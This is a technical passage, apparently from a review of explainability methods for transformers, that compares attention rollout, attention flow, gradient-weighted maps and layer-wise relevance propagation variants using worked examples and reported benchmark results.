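So rollout gives an exact additive decomposition under two conditions. Every value-to-output map must be the identity, and each rollout weight must be multiplied by its token's score W_ℓ e_t. (The first condition can be relaxed, since each map only needs to preserve the final layer's score for a vector.) The factor 2^L is the same for all tokens, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Without the scores, rollout weights, like the weights of a single head, cannot show the sign of a token's contribution.

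In the two-layer example, rollout gives "great" 0.30, "food" 0.225, "slow" 0.225 and [CLS] 0.25. If the second layer added its average instead of subtracting it, both maps would be the identity. Multiplying each rollout weight by four and by the token's score would then give the exact contributions, 2.4 for "great", 0 for "food" and −2.7 for "slow", and the output would be −0.3. But the second layer subtracts its average, so the true contributions are −0.4, 0 and 1.5. The two networks have identical attention weights and hence identical rollout, yet they assign the review to opposite classes. Rollout also ranks "great" first, although "slow" has the larger effect. Multiplying by the scores is worse, because it gives both words the wrong sign.

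A milder departure from the identity also changes the right mixture. If a layer's map multiplies every vector by a positive number m, then I + m A_k is proportional to a mixture with weight 1/(1 + m) on the identity and m/(1 + m) on attention, so equal weights are correct only for m = 1. If m is negative, one weight is negative, except at m = −1, where no such mixture exists.

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, object to fixed shares for this reason and to averaging all heads equally. Their method, GradSkip, computes the shares for each layer and image. The attention path's share is the total of |gradient × activation| at the layer's output, divided by that total plus the corresponding total at the layer's input. If the layer's output already includes the residual, though, the attention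 path gets a share of one half even when it adds nothing. GradSkip also cannot represent a layer that reverses a sign, because it builds its scores from non-negative quantities such as absolute values. Buratti and colleagues nevertheless report better faithfulness than existing methods on two image-classification datasets, with less than a fourteenth of the computation of the best earlier method.

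Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making "many simplifying assumptions". Later work with rollout keeps the equal mixture but describes the result more cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as describing only propagation through attention, not how the network's internal vectors evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to an image transformer and notes that the resulting map does not depend on the class being explained.

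### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same mixed weights as capacities on the connections between each position in one layer and every position in the layer below. A flow assigns each connection an amount no greater than its capacity, and the total entering an intermediate position must equal the total leaving it. The attention flow of an input token is the largest amount that can travel from the read-out position to that token. A single route can carry no more than its smallest capacity, so flow uses the minimum of the weights along a route, whereas rollout uses their product.

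In the two-layer example, four routes lead from [CLS] to "great". They pass through the first-layer outputs at [CLS], "great", "food" and "slow". The smallest capacities along these routes are 0.25, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to a flow of 0.75. "Food" and "slow" each get 0.55. These flows don't correspond to anything the network computes, since it multiplies weights and never takes a minimum. They also can't show whether a token's contribution is positive or negative.

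Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods by computing their rank correlation with two other importance measures. One measure replaces each token with [UNK] and records the change in the probability of the correct class, and the other uses input gradients. The table shows the correlations for last-layer attention.

| Method | Verb task, [UNK] replacement | Verb task, gradients | DistilBERT on SST-2, gradients |
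|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The improvement on the verb task is large, but that task usually depends on one noun, and a method that finds the noun will do well even without signed scores. For the sentence "the article on NNP large systems", both methods give high weights to the subject "article" and to "systems", a plural noun that could mislead the model. A signed attribution could show whether "systems" pushed the prediction towards the plural. On sentiment, where words regularly push the prediction in opposite directions, the correlations are close to zero for all three methods.

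### Attention flows as Shapley values

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, by Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky, gives a theoretical justification for attention flow by showing that it is a Shapley value. The players are tokens or positions in a single layer, and the payoff of a set of players is the total flow through them in one maximum flow computed on the whole graph. Removing a player lowers the payoff by exactly the flow through that player, whichever other players are present. The player's average contribution over all orders of adding players, which is its Shapley value, therefore equals its flow.

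The proof is correct for this game, but it uses nothing specific to attention. The game is additive, like the substitute game of Eggen and colleagues, so its Shapley values are the terms of the sum. The proof would still work if these terms were chosen at random, or if they were the attention weights. In the three-token example, a game that assigns each set the sum of its members' weights has the Shapley values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

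Ethayarajh and Jurafsky nevertheless state that no game has unequal attention weights as its Shapley values. Their proof assumes a particular payoff, in which each player contributes the attention it gives to others, and the claim doesn't hold for arbitrary games. It does hold for the game most readers have in mind, where the payoff is the classifier's output on the remaining words. Attention flows aren't the Shapley values of that game either.

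Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff is not the correctness of the prediction and say that it reflects the model's confidence. With a single read-out token, it does not reflect confidence either. The mixed weights that leave each position sum to 1, so the total flow out of [CLS] is 1 for every text.

A less trivial game would recompute the maximum flow for each set of players. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, show that the argument then fails, because players in one layer can compete for capacity in the next. Suppose that a position gives weight 0.5 to each of two tokens but receives a weight of only 0.5. The maximum flow is 0.5 with either token alone or with both, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm may send all of the flow through one token and none through the other, which breaks the symmetry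 condition. Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a set's payoff as the sum. They call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial.

### When the maximum flow is not unique

A second problem is that tokens competing for capacity can often share the maximum flow in more than one way, even though its total is unique. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) wrote the same problem as two graphs that differ only in the direction of their edges. For every input sentence they tried, a solver found the same total for both graphs but different flows through the tokens. They conclude that the attributions of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are not well defined.

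In the two-layer example, the attribution of "great" could be any number from 0 to 0.75 and still satisfy the definition. The total flow out of [CLS] is 1. In one maximum flow, "great" gets nothing, because the first-layer output at [CLS] sends its 0.5 to the [CLS] embedding and the words' outputs send their shares to "food" and "slow". Another maximum flow sends 0.75 to "great", and there are maximum flows for every value in between.

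Rollout is another of these maximum flows. If each position passes on what it receives in proportion to its weights, no pipe exceeds its capacity and the total flow is 1. This holds for any number of layers with one read-out token. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that flow values can be Shapley values but rollout values cannot. If a solver returned the rollout flow, however, the two sets of values would be identical.

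Azarkhalili and Libbrecht repair the definition with a log barrier. To the objective of the flow problem they add the term

−μ Σ [log(x_e) + log(cap_e − x_e)],

where x_e is the flow through pipe e, cap_e is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The term grows without limit as a flow approaches zero or its capacity, so it pushes each flow towards the interior of its range. It also makes the objective strictly convex, which guarantees a single solution. In the example, a vanishingly weak barrier on the attention weights gives "great" 0.30, "food" 0.23 and "slow" 0.22, almost the same as rollout.

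The barrier makes the flow unique but does not connect it more closely to the classifier's output. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use the same argument as before to prove that the new flows are Shapley values, with a payoff that sums the flows from a single calculation on the whole graph.

They also change the capacities. Their best version, AGF, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. They compared AGF with fifteen other methods on BERT classifiers. The table shows how much the predicted class's probability dropped on average when they masked the highest-scoring tokens first, the measure Han and colleagues used. A larger drop is better.

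| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow with attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. Flow with ordinary attention weights did slightly better than raw attention on four and worse on IMDB. Most of AGF's advantage therefore seems to come from the gradients. AGF led on four datasets, though its margin over integrated gradients on Amazon and AG News was only 0.005. Two methods did better than AGF on Yelp, a result Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute to slang and typing errors. Solving the flow problem took 2.3 seconds for one short sentence, compared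 with 0.15 for rollout and 2.7 for integrated gradients.

### Multiplying gradient-weighted maps

The combination of gradients and rollout is older than AGF. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), which researchers have since applied to medical images, audio and crop forecasts. For each layer k, it computes the same gradient-weighted attention matrix as AGF, written G_k here. GAE then adds the identity and multiplies the layers as rollout does:

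(I + G_L) ··· (I + G₁).

For one head and one layer, this gives the words the same values as the substitute game of Eggen and colleagues, 1.0 for "great" and 0 for the other two. With more layers, the products are harder to justify. In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (submitted, not yet peer-reviewed), Cui and Fan (2026) point out that a gradient-weighted entry is already a contribution to the output. Ordinary attention weights are proportions, and so are their products. But if the output is a length in metres, each entry of G_k is also in metres and a product of two entries is in square metres, so GAE adds quantities with different units.

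As a result, GAE's relative scores depend on the scale of the output. In the two-layer example it gives "great" 1.0, "food" 0 and "slow" 1.69. The score for "slow" is the sum of a single entry, 1.30, and a product of two entries, 0.39. Multiplying the final layer by 10 doesn't change the classification, but it multiplies the single entries by 10 and the products by 100. The scores become 10, 0 and 52, so the score for "slow" goes from 1.7 to 5.2 times the score for "great". At either scale "great" has the wrong sign, because GAE keeps its positive contribution through the first layer and discards the negative one that cancels it.

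Cui and Fan demonstrate the effect with three tokens and three attention layers. For small inputs, the single entries give the two patch tokens 0.0472 and 0.0496, and the products add only 0.0010 and 0.0013. When they multiply the inputs by 10,000 and keep the same attention weights, the single entries give 473 and 496, but the products add 4.8 million and 8.6 million.

They then checked which case applies in practice. For a standard image transformer and 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the mean gradient-weighted entry was 0.00002, and only 4 of 2.3 billion entries reached 1. With entries this small, the products are negligible, and GAE is in effect the sum of the gradient-weighted maps over the layers. Removing image patches in the order given by that sum produced almost the same curves as GAE. So the invalid products seem to have little effect in this model, but the entries are not guaranteed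 to be small elsewhere.

The sum is not a correct attribution to input tokens either. In the two-layer example, if we keep the negative entries and add the [CLS] rows of the two maps, we get 0.52, −0.12 and 0.70. These add up to 1.1, so the sum is complete when [CLS] starts at 0. But the second layer's entry for "food" measures the contribution of the vector at that position, which by then contains a share of "great" and "slow". The exact contribution of the word "food" is 0. Removing the products from GAE therefore fixes the units but also removes the step that would trace the vectors back to the words.

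Cui and Fan propose replacing GAE with Cumulative Asset Holdings, which applies integrated gradients to the inputs of every layer and adds up each token's scores. This avoids the products and the one-step gradient, but the problem of mixed positions remains because the scores for an upper layer also belong to positions. With attention held fixed, the method gives "great" −0.88, "food" −0.12 and "slow" 2.80. These scores sum to 1.80, while the output is 1.1, because each layer distributes the same output again and the sum leaves out [CLS]'s share in the second layer.

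## Relevance propagation through attention layers

GAE multiplies contributions from different layers, which mixes units. Summing the gradient-weighted maps over the layers credits positions in the upper layers without tracing that credit back to the words. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoids both problems. It starts with the output, divides it among the inputs of the last operation, and then divides each share among the inputs of the operation before, until it reaches the token embeddings. These shares, called relevance, stay in the units of the output.

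### Dividing the output at each operation

In a linear layer, each neuron is a sum of contributions, and LRP divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to them. Suppose a neuron's two inputs contribute 3 and −1, so its value is 2, and its relevance is 6. The inputs then receive 6 × 3/2 = 9 and 6 × (−1)/2 = −3, which add up to 6. Implementations add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, which gives the ε-rule its name. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately passes the relevance on unchanged. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in every layer should sum to the model's output. This property, conservation, is completeness applied to each layer.

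In a network with only linear layers, LRP assigns each input a relevance equal to its value times its total weight. These relevances sum exactly to the output, and each equals the amount by which the output falls when that input is set to zero. Transformers contain three operations that the linear rule does not cover: products of two computed quantities, the softmax, and normalisation. The variants of LRP for transformers differ in how they handle these operations.

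Gradient times input is one such variant. Ali and colleagues rewrite the chain rule as

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) (x_i / y_j) R(y_j),

where R is the relevance, x_i are the inputs of an operation and y_j its outputs. One can then check each operation separately for lost or added relevance. A normalisation layer loses almost all of it. The layer's output hardly changes if one doubles its input, so the derivative in the direction of the input is close to zero. With a variance of 1 and the usual stabiliser of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

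### Crediting only the values

The remedy of Ali and colleagues for gradient times input, holding the attention weights and the normalisation factors fixed, is also an LRP method. Later papers call it CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It applies the linear rule to the attention layer:

R(x_t) = Σ_j [α_jt x_t / Σ_r α_jr x_r] R(y_j).

Here x_t is one coordinate of the vector at position t, y_j is the same coordinate of the output at position j, and α_jt is the weight that position j gives to position t. Keys and queries get no relevance.

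In the one-head classifier, coordinate p of the averaged value vector ṽ starts with relevance W_p ṽ_p, where W_p is the final layer's weight for that coordinate. The rule gives token t the share W_p α_t v_tp, and summing over coordinates gives the token a total of α_t u_t. CP-LRP therefore returns the exact direct contributions, which are 1.0, 0 and −0.6 in the three-token example. With two layers, it returns the path totals from the previous section.

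In trained networks, the sums of the scores followed the output much more closely than those of gradient times input. Ali and colleagues suspect that bias terms cause the small remaining gaps. With both constants, CP-LRP also had the best results on all nine of their datasets, both when they added the highest-ranked tokens first and when they removed the lowest-ranked first. On SST-2, for example, CP-LRP scored 0.908 when they added the highest-ranked tokens first, compared with 0.847 for gradient times input.

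### Splitting credit between weights and values

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP leaves the softmax out of the explanation instead of finding a rule for it. Their method, AttnLRP, adds two rules. The first covers products. When N factors are multiplied together, each gets 1/N of the product's relevance. The second comes from replacing the softmax by its linear approximation at the actual logits:

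R(s_t) = s_t [R(α_t) − α_t Σ_r R(α_r)].

In the one-head classifier, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The final layer divides f among the coordinates of ṽ, as before.
2. Each coordinate is a sum of products α_t v_tp. Each product splits its share equally, so the attention weight and the value vector of token t each get ½ α_t u_t.
3. The weights together hold ½ f. The softmax rule turns this into R(s_t) = ½ α_t s_t (u_t − f).
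4. The logit is itself a sum of products, of query and key entries. The key of token t gets half of R(s_t), and the query gets the other half.

Token t therefore receives

½ α_t u_t + ¼ α_t s_t (u_t − f),

and the query receives ¼ Cov_α(s, u), the covariance that appeared in the sum for gradient times input. These formulas assume no bias vectors and a negligible ε.

| Token | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, through the value | AttnLRP, through the logit | AttnLRP, total |
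|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| food | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| slow | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| [CLS] (query) | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The total is ½ (f + Cov_α(s, u)), or 0.54 instead of 0.4. This is half of the 1.08 that gradient times input gives to the three words when the query stays fixed, not half of the 1.77 that includes the [CLS] embedding. The individual scores are not half of the gradient times input scores, because AttnLRP moves half of each logit term to the query.

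### Where the relevance is lost or gained

The softmax step causes the mismatch. It receives 0.20 and passes on 0.34. A linear approximation of the softmax has a constant term in addition to the terms for the logits, and the constant has its own share of the relevance, which goes to no token. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that such a bias term absorbs relevance and that this technically violates conservation. In the classifier its share is

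½ (f − Cov_α(s, u)),

which is −0.14 in the example. Counting it restores the total of 0.4. Because the share is negative here, the tokens and the query receive more than the output instead of less.

Achtibat et al. claim that the product and normalisation rules strictly conserve relevance, and the calculation supports this for the product rule. You et al. claim that the product and softmax rules together conserve relevance locally. This is too strong, because on a single head the scores add up to the output only if the covariance happens to equal f.

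Another special case is a head whose logits are all equal, so that it averages the text. The covariance is then zero and the total is f/2, so half of the head's contribution disappears. A residual connection keeps all of its relevance, so the head looks half as important as it is compared with the residual route.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use the same softmax approximation and describe it as non-conservative. They give the value, key and query routes adjustable weights μ_V, μ_K and μ_Q that sum to 1. For the one-head classifier, this makes the score of token t

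μ_V α_t u_t + μ_K α_t s_t (u_t − f),

while the query gets μ_Q Cov_α(s, u). CP-LRP corresponds to the weights 1, 0 and 0, and AttnLRP to ½, ¼ and ¼. The total is μ_V f + (1 − μ_V) Cov_α(s, u), so it equals the output for every text only when the values get everything.

That does not settle which weights are best in a deep network. On Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, the method of Jantsch and colleagues had the highest combined score on three datasets in tests that either removed the top-ranked tokens or kept only those tokens. They compared it with attention weights, gradients and two other decompositions, but not with CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

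### The same product with different brackets

Sundararajan et al. proposed implementation invariance as an axiom. Two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, however they compute it. They rearranged ReLU units to show that LRP violates this axiom. You et al. give a short proof that AttnLRP's product rule violates it too.

Let y = x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, so y = 24. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, splitting the relevance equally at each multiplication first gives 12 to the product x₁x₂ and 12 to x₃, and then divides the product's 12 between x₁ and x₂. The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ therefore receive 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, they receive 12, 6 and 6.

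| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three factors at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The third row, which is not part of the proof, applies the rule of Achtibat et al. for N factors to the whole product, so it does not depend on the bracketing. Its attributions are also the Shapley values when absent factors are set to zero. You et al. suggest a similar remedy, treating larger blocks of the attention calculation as a single operation, but do not develop it. Crediting only the last factor, as CP-LRP does with the values, also gives the same attributions for both bracketings. These are 0, 0 and 24, even though setting any of the three factors to zero makes the output zero.

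The proof applies directly to linear attention, which multiplies queries, keys and values without a softmax. Computing the product as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV) gives the same result. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and trained them to 85% accuracy on MNIST handwritten digits at 14 × 14 pixels. They correlated the pixel scores of the two versions with each other and with the leave-one-out effects.

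| Method | Agreement between versions | With leave-one-out, version 1 | With leave-one-out, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The two versions are similar, but their agreement of 0.79 confirms that the brackets matter in a trained network. Integrated gradients pass the invariance test but correlate negatively with the leave-one-out effects, so invariance alone does not make a method good at predicting the effects of deletion.

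In ordinary attention, the softmax sits between the two products, so the second bracketing is not possible. You et al. say that standard attention may also violate the axiom, and the three-token example shows that it does. Adding an embedding coordinate that lowers every logit by ln 10, as in the discussion of gradient times input, leaves the network's attention weights and output unchanged on every text. But it changes AttnLRP's attributions for "great", "food" and "slow" from 0.82, −0.03 and −0.42 to 0.36, 0.04 and −0.03, so the complaint about the service nearly disappears from the explanation. CP-LRP gives 1.0, 0 and −0.6 in both networks.

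As with gradient times input, the cause is the factor s_t, which depends on the absolute size of the logit.

### Agreement with leave-one-out effects in BERT

You et al. next fine-tuned BERT-base on the film-review datasets SST and IMDB. They masked each token in turn and computed the correlation between the resulting changes in the predicted class's logit and each method's scores. They also ran a deletion test, removing tokens step by step, once from the lowest-scoring up and once from the highest-scoring down. The deletion score is the average output in the first run minus that in the second, so higher is better.

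| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP matches the leave-one-out effects much better on SST, and You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. On IMDB the two methods are practically tied, which You et al. suggest is because longer texts contain more correlated words.

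On SST, the order reverses in the deletion test, where AttnLRP scores 0.83 and CP-LRP 0.79. AttnLRP leads because removing its top-ranked tokens first lowers the average output to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP is better at identifying unimportant tokens, since the output stays at 1.00 when these are removed first, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, CP-LRP wins the deletion test as well, although the paper's introduction describes it as generally behind on such measures.

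Leave-one-out effects (first row of the table) are the reference for the correlations, but ranking words by them does worse in the deletion test than either form of LRP, and on IMDB it reaches less than half of the LRP scores. This is expected when texts contain redundant words. Deleting one such word has little effect, so the ranking does not put these words first, although removing all of them would change the output. A high correlation with leave-one-out effects therefore means that a method predicts single deletions well, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method predicts the removal of many words.

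The scaling of the scores could also affect the correlations. The paper states that the scores for each text were scaled to sum to 1. If this means dividing by the plain sum, any text whose scores have a negative sum gets all its signs reversed. Leave-one-out effects in a long text nearly cancel, as the formula for one head showed, so their sum could easily be negative. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would avoid the problem.

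To locate the error, You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with the CP-LRP rule in one of BERT's 12 layers at a time, in the first k layers, or in the last k layers. The correlation improved most when they changed middle and later layers. On SST, the gains from changing a single layer peaked around layers 6 and 10, and when they changed the first k layers, the correlation rose steeply from layer 6 on. In the early layers, AttnLRP's rule sometimes did better.

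They point out that attention is flatter in several of the middle and later layers, and propose that this matters in two ways. First, a uniform attention distribution reflects the default behaviour of a softmax instead of evidence in the text. Second, a linear approximation misses the large effect of removing a token whose logit is high but similar to the others. The one-head formula suggests a third mechanism. In a flat head the covariance is small, so AttnLRP drops about half of the head's contribution, while the residual connection keeps all of its contribution. CP-LRP does not have this imbalance. You and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

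### The case for crediting attention weights

The best argument for AttnLRP is that the attention weights are part of the calculation. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to a word that affects the output only by directing attention. This matters little in the one-head classifier, where the query is the same for every text and the 0.17 that AttnLRP assigns to it doesn't help explain a particular review. But in an upper layer, the query depends on the words. If the word "but" changes the read-out vector in the first layer so that the second layer attends to the end of the sentence, AttnLRP can pass the query's share of relevance back to "but". CP-LRP credits "but" only for what its own vector adds along the value routes.

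Ali and colleagues defend their choice by pointing to LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network with gates that scale the signal. Treating those gates as constants had already given better explanations than gradients did. This is evidence about performance, but it does not answer the objection that something is missing.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method on larger models than BERT, namely the image transformer ViT-B-16 and the language model LLaMA 2-7b. They replaced tokens or image patches step by step, once starting with the lowest-scoring and once with the highest-scoring, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a higher value is better.

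| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP leads in every column, including on IMDB, where You and colleagues found CP-LRP ahead in BERT. The two studies used different models and different ways of removing tokens, so their results don't contradict each other. In the image column, AttnLRP and the stronger version of CP-LRP both use the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in linear layers. For the image model, the choice of rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention. Changing from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, while including the attention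 weights added only 0.13.

In a third test, Achtibat and colleagues used questions whose answers appear in a given passage and checked whether the highest-scoring token lay inside the answer. On Flan-T5-XL, it did in 94% of cases for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP. On Mixtral 8x7b, it did in 96% of cases for AttnLRP and 50% for CP-LRP. They attribute the large gap on Mixtral to other parts of the model, which uses a further softmax to choose among specialised feed-forward networks and has multiplicative gates inside those networks. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the rule for attention itself. CP-LRP's results also depend on how relevance is propagated outside attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that the early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the activation functions of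 the MLPs.

### A game played backward through the network

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a two-player game. Play starts at the output, and each move goes from a neuron to one of its inputs. A move along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's attribution is the total weight of the routes that end there, with each route counted as positive or negative according to whose turn it is when the route ends. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that the equilibrium of one such game gives the gradient and the equilibrium of another gives a family of LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately.

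Rules in this family scale a neuron's positive and negative contributions separately so that each group sums to 1. They then multiply the neuron's relevance by a for the positive group and by −b for the negative group, where b = a − 1. If the value vectors in the three-token example have a single coordinate, the common choice a = 2 gives "great" 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and "slow" −0.4. With a = 1, "great" gets 0.4 and "slow" gets 0. Both results add up to f, but neither matches the direct contributions of 1.0 and −0.6. Holding attention fixed therefore gives α_t u_t only when combined with the proportional rule for linear layers.

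At an attention layer, the game takes the softmax weights as a given reference for moving between positions, and all routes continue through the values. The paper proves that the equilibrium then equals the LRP rule for the layer with its attention weights fixed. CP-LRP's treatment of attention therefore corresponds to a game, but this gives no independent reason to prefer it, because the game assumes the weights. The paper describes the result as an explanation of the network given its actual attention pattern, and notes that the architecture does not determine a unique game.

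Its experiments on ViT-B/16 gave mixed results. The best version of the game placed 71% of its attribution inside the object that defines the image's class, compared with 64% for AttnLRP. Using ordinary gradients through the attention block lowered the game's figure to 62%. When the highest-ranked 20% of pixels were removed, AttnLRP scored best, with 6.43 against 7.48 (lower is better). The first test compares attributions with human outlines of the object, so it measures plausibility, as does the comparison with words marked by annotators.

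## What a proof for deep transformers would need

Relevance propagation produces scores for a transformer of any depth, but only experiments show how well these scores predict the effect of changing the text. Lopardo and colleagues proved their two theorems, on gradients and on LIME, for a single layer. They warn that approximation errors may accumulate and grow through further layers, and that assumptions suited to one layer may not hold in deeper networks. Garreau's group does not appear to have published a multi-layer version of either theorem since.

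Both proofs use the fact that in one layer with a [CLS] read-out, a word's logit and score depend only on the word and its position. This is no longer true after the first layer, because each position's vector is a mixture of the whole text, and the next layer computes its query, keys and values from these mixtures.

### The gradient in two layers

The two-layer network from the path expansion, with one head per layer and no MLPs or normalisation, is enough to show what happens. Let B₁ = W_qᵀW_k / √d_att for the first layer, so that the attention logit from position r to position p is e_r · B₁e_p, and define B₂ the same way for the second layer. The first layer adds m_r = Σ_p A₁[r,p] M₁e_p at position r, which gives x_r = e_r + m_r.

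Now change the embedding e_t of one word by a small vector δ. At every position r, the first layer's output changes by

A₁[r,t] M₁δ + A₁[r,t] (e_r · B₁δ)(M₁e_t − m_r),

through the word's value and through its key. At the word's own position there are two additions,

δ + Σ_p A₁[t,p] (δ · B₁e_p)(M₁e_p − m_t),

which come from the residual connection and from the word's query. Write Δ_r for the total change at position r. Let u_r = W_ℓM₂x_r be the score that the second layer gives to position r, and h = Σ_r A₂[c,r] u_r. The output then changes by

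Δf = W_ℓΔ_c + Σ_r A₂[c,r] W_ℓM₂Δ_r + Σ_r A₂[c,r] (u_r − h)(x_c · B₂Δ_r) + Σ_r A₂[c,r] (u_r − h)(Δ_c · B₂x_r).

These terms are the effects through the second layer's residual connection, values, keys and query. The factor u_r − h corresponds to u_t − f in Theorem 4.1.

For a word other than [CLS], substituting the changes Δ_r gives twelve kinds of term. Holding attention fixed keeps only three, the three columns of the earlier two-layer table. The other nine each contain the change in at least one logit. With L layers there can be up to 4^L kinds instead of 2^L, or about 16.8 million instead of 4,096 for a network of BERT's depth.

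Automatic differentiation adds up all of these terms in one backward pass, so the gradient is easy to compute. The obstacle to a proof is that the gradient no longer has the form "attention weight times something simple", which made the comparison with attention possible. The word's query term contains the weights that the word gives to others, and none that it receives. Through this term, a word that no position attends to in the first layer can still affect the output if the second layer attends to its position.

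The change in the second layer's query can greatly alter a word's effect. In the two-layer example, the path total of "food" is 0, and masking the word with all other logits unchanged gives it an effect of −0.47. Suppose instead that [CLS] picks up "food" in the first layer and that this shapes its query in the second. Deleting the word might then give "great" and "slow" second-layer weights of 5/7 and 2/7 instead of 2/7 and 5/7. Because the second layer subtracts its average, the extra weight on "great" lowers the output. The output falls from 1.1 to −0.57, so the review's predicted class changes and the effect of "food" is +1.67. Depending on the new query, the effect can be anything between −1.9 (all the weight on "slow") and 3.1 (all of it on "great").

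### Residual connections in a stack

The remark of Lopardo and colleagues that residual connections are easy to add is correct for one layer, but it does not extend to deeper networks. (Their own conclusion lists residual connections among the extensions they still want to work out.)

In a stack, the sum x_r = e_r + m_r enters the next layer's logits, which are products of two such sums:

x_c · B₂x_r = e_c · B₂e_r + e_c · B₂m_r + m_c · B₂e_r + m_c · B₂m_r.

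Only the first of the four terms depends on a single word, as a logit does in the one-layer classifier, while the others depend on the text. The softmax exponentiates their sum, which makes a position's weight proportional to a product of four factors, so we cannot say how much of the weight is due to the residual connection. Linearity helps only once the weights are fixed, which is the case the path expansion covers.

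### Flat attention in the LIME proof

The proof of Theorem 5.1 depends on replacing the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages. This replacement requires many terms of comparable size in the softmax denominator.

The ratio of the averages underestimates the average weight of the other tokens when one word dominates the attention. If one of 256 positions has an exponentiated logit of 255 and every other token, including [UNK], has 1, that word holds half of the attention. If it survives in half of LIME's shortened texts, any other token has an average weight of 0.00293, but the ratio of the averages gives 0.00261, which is 11% too low. For a word that holds 90% of the attention, the ratio is 67% too low. Such concentrated attention is not unusual. In the example sentence from the 2025 slides, "great" and "bad" together hold a third of the attention.

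In the second layer, the denominator is Σ_r exp(x_c · B₂x_r), and every term contains x_c. If the first layer's attention is flat, x_c is an average over many words and varies little between shortened texts with the same number of removals, so the denominator is still stable. But if one word holds a fixed share of the first layer's attention, removing it changes x_c by an amount that does not shrink as the window grows. All T_max terms then change together, and the standard deviation of the denominator grows like T_max instead of √T_max. The lemma's error bound for one token is then of order 1/T_max, as large as the token's own term. So peaked attention in the first layer can invalidate the argument in the second, even if the second layer's attention is flat.

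Some of this movement has no effect, because an equal shift in all logits cancels in the softmax. The lemma does not account for this because it depends only on the size of the denominator's fluctuations. The appendix's exact variance formula does not apply either, because it requires each position's exponentiated logit to take only two values, one for the word and one for [UNK]. In the second layer, the logit can differ for every set of surviving words.

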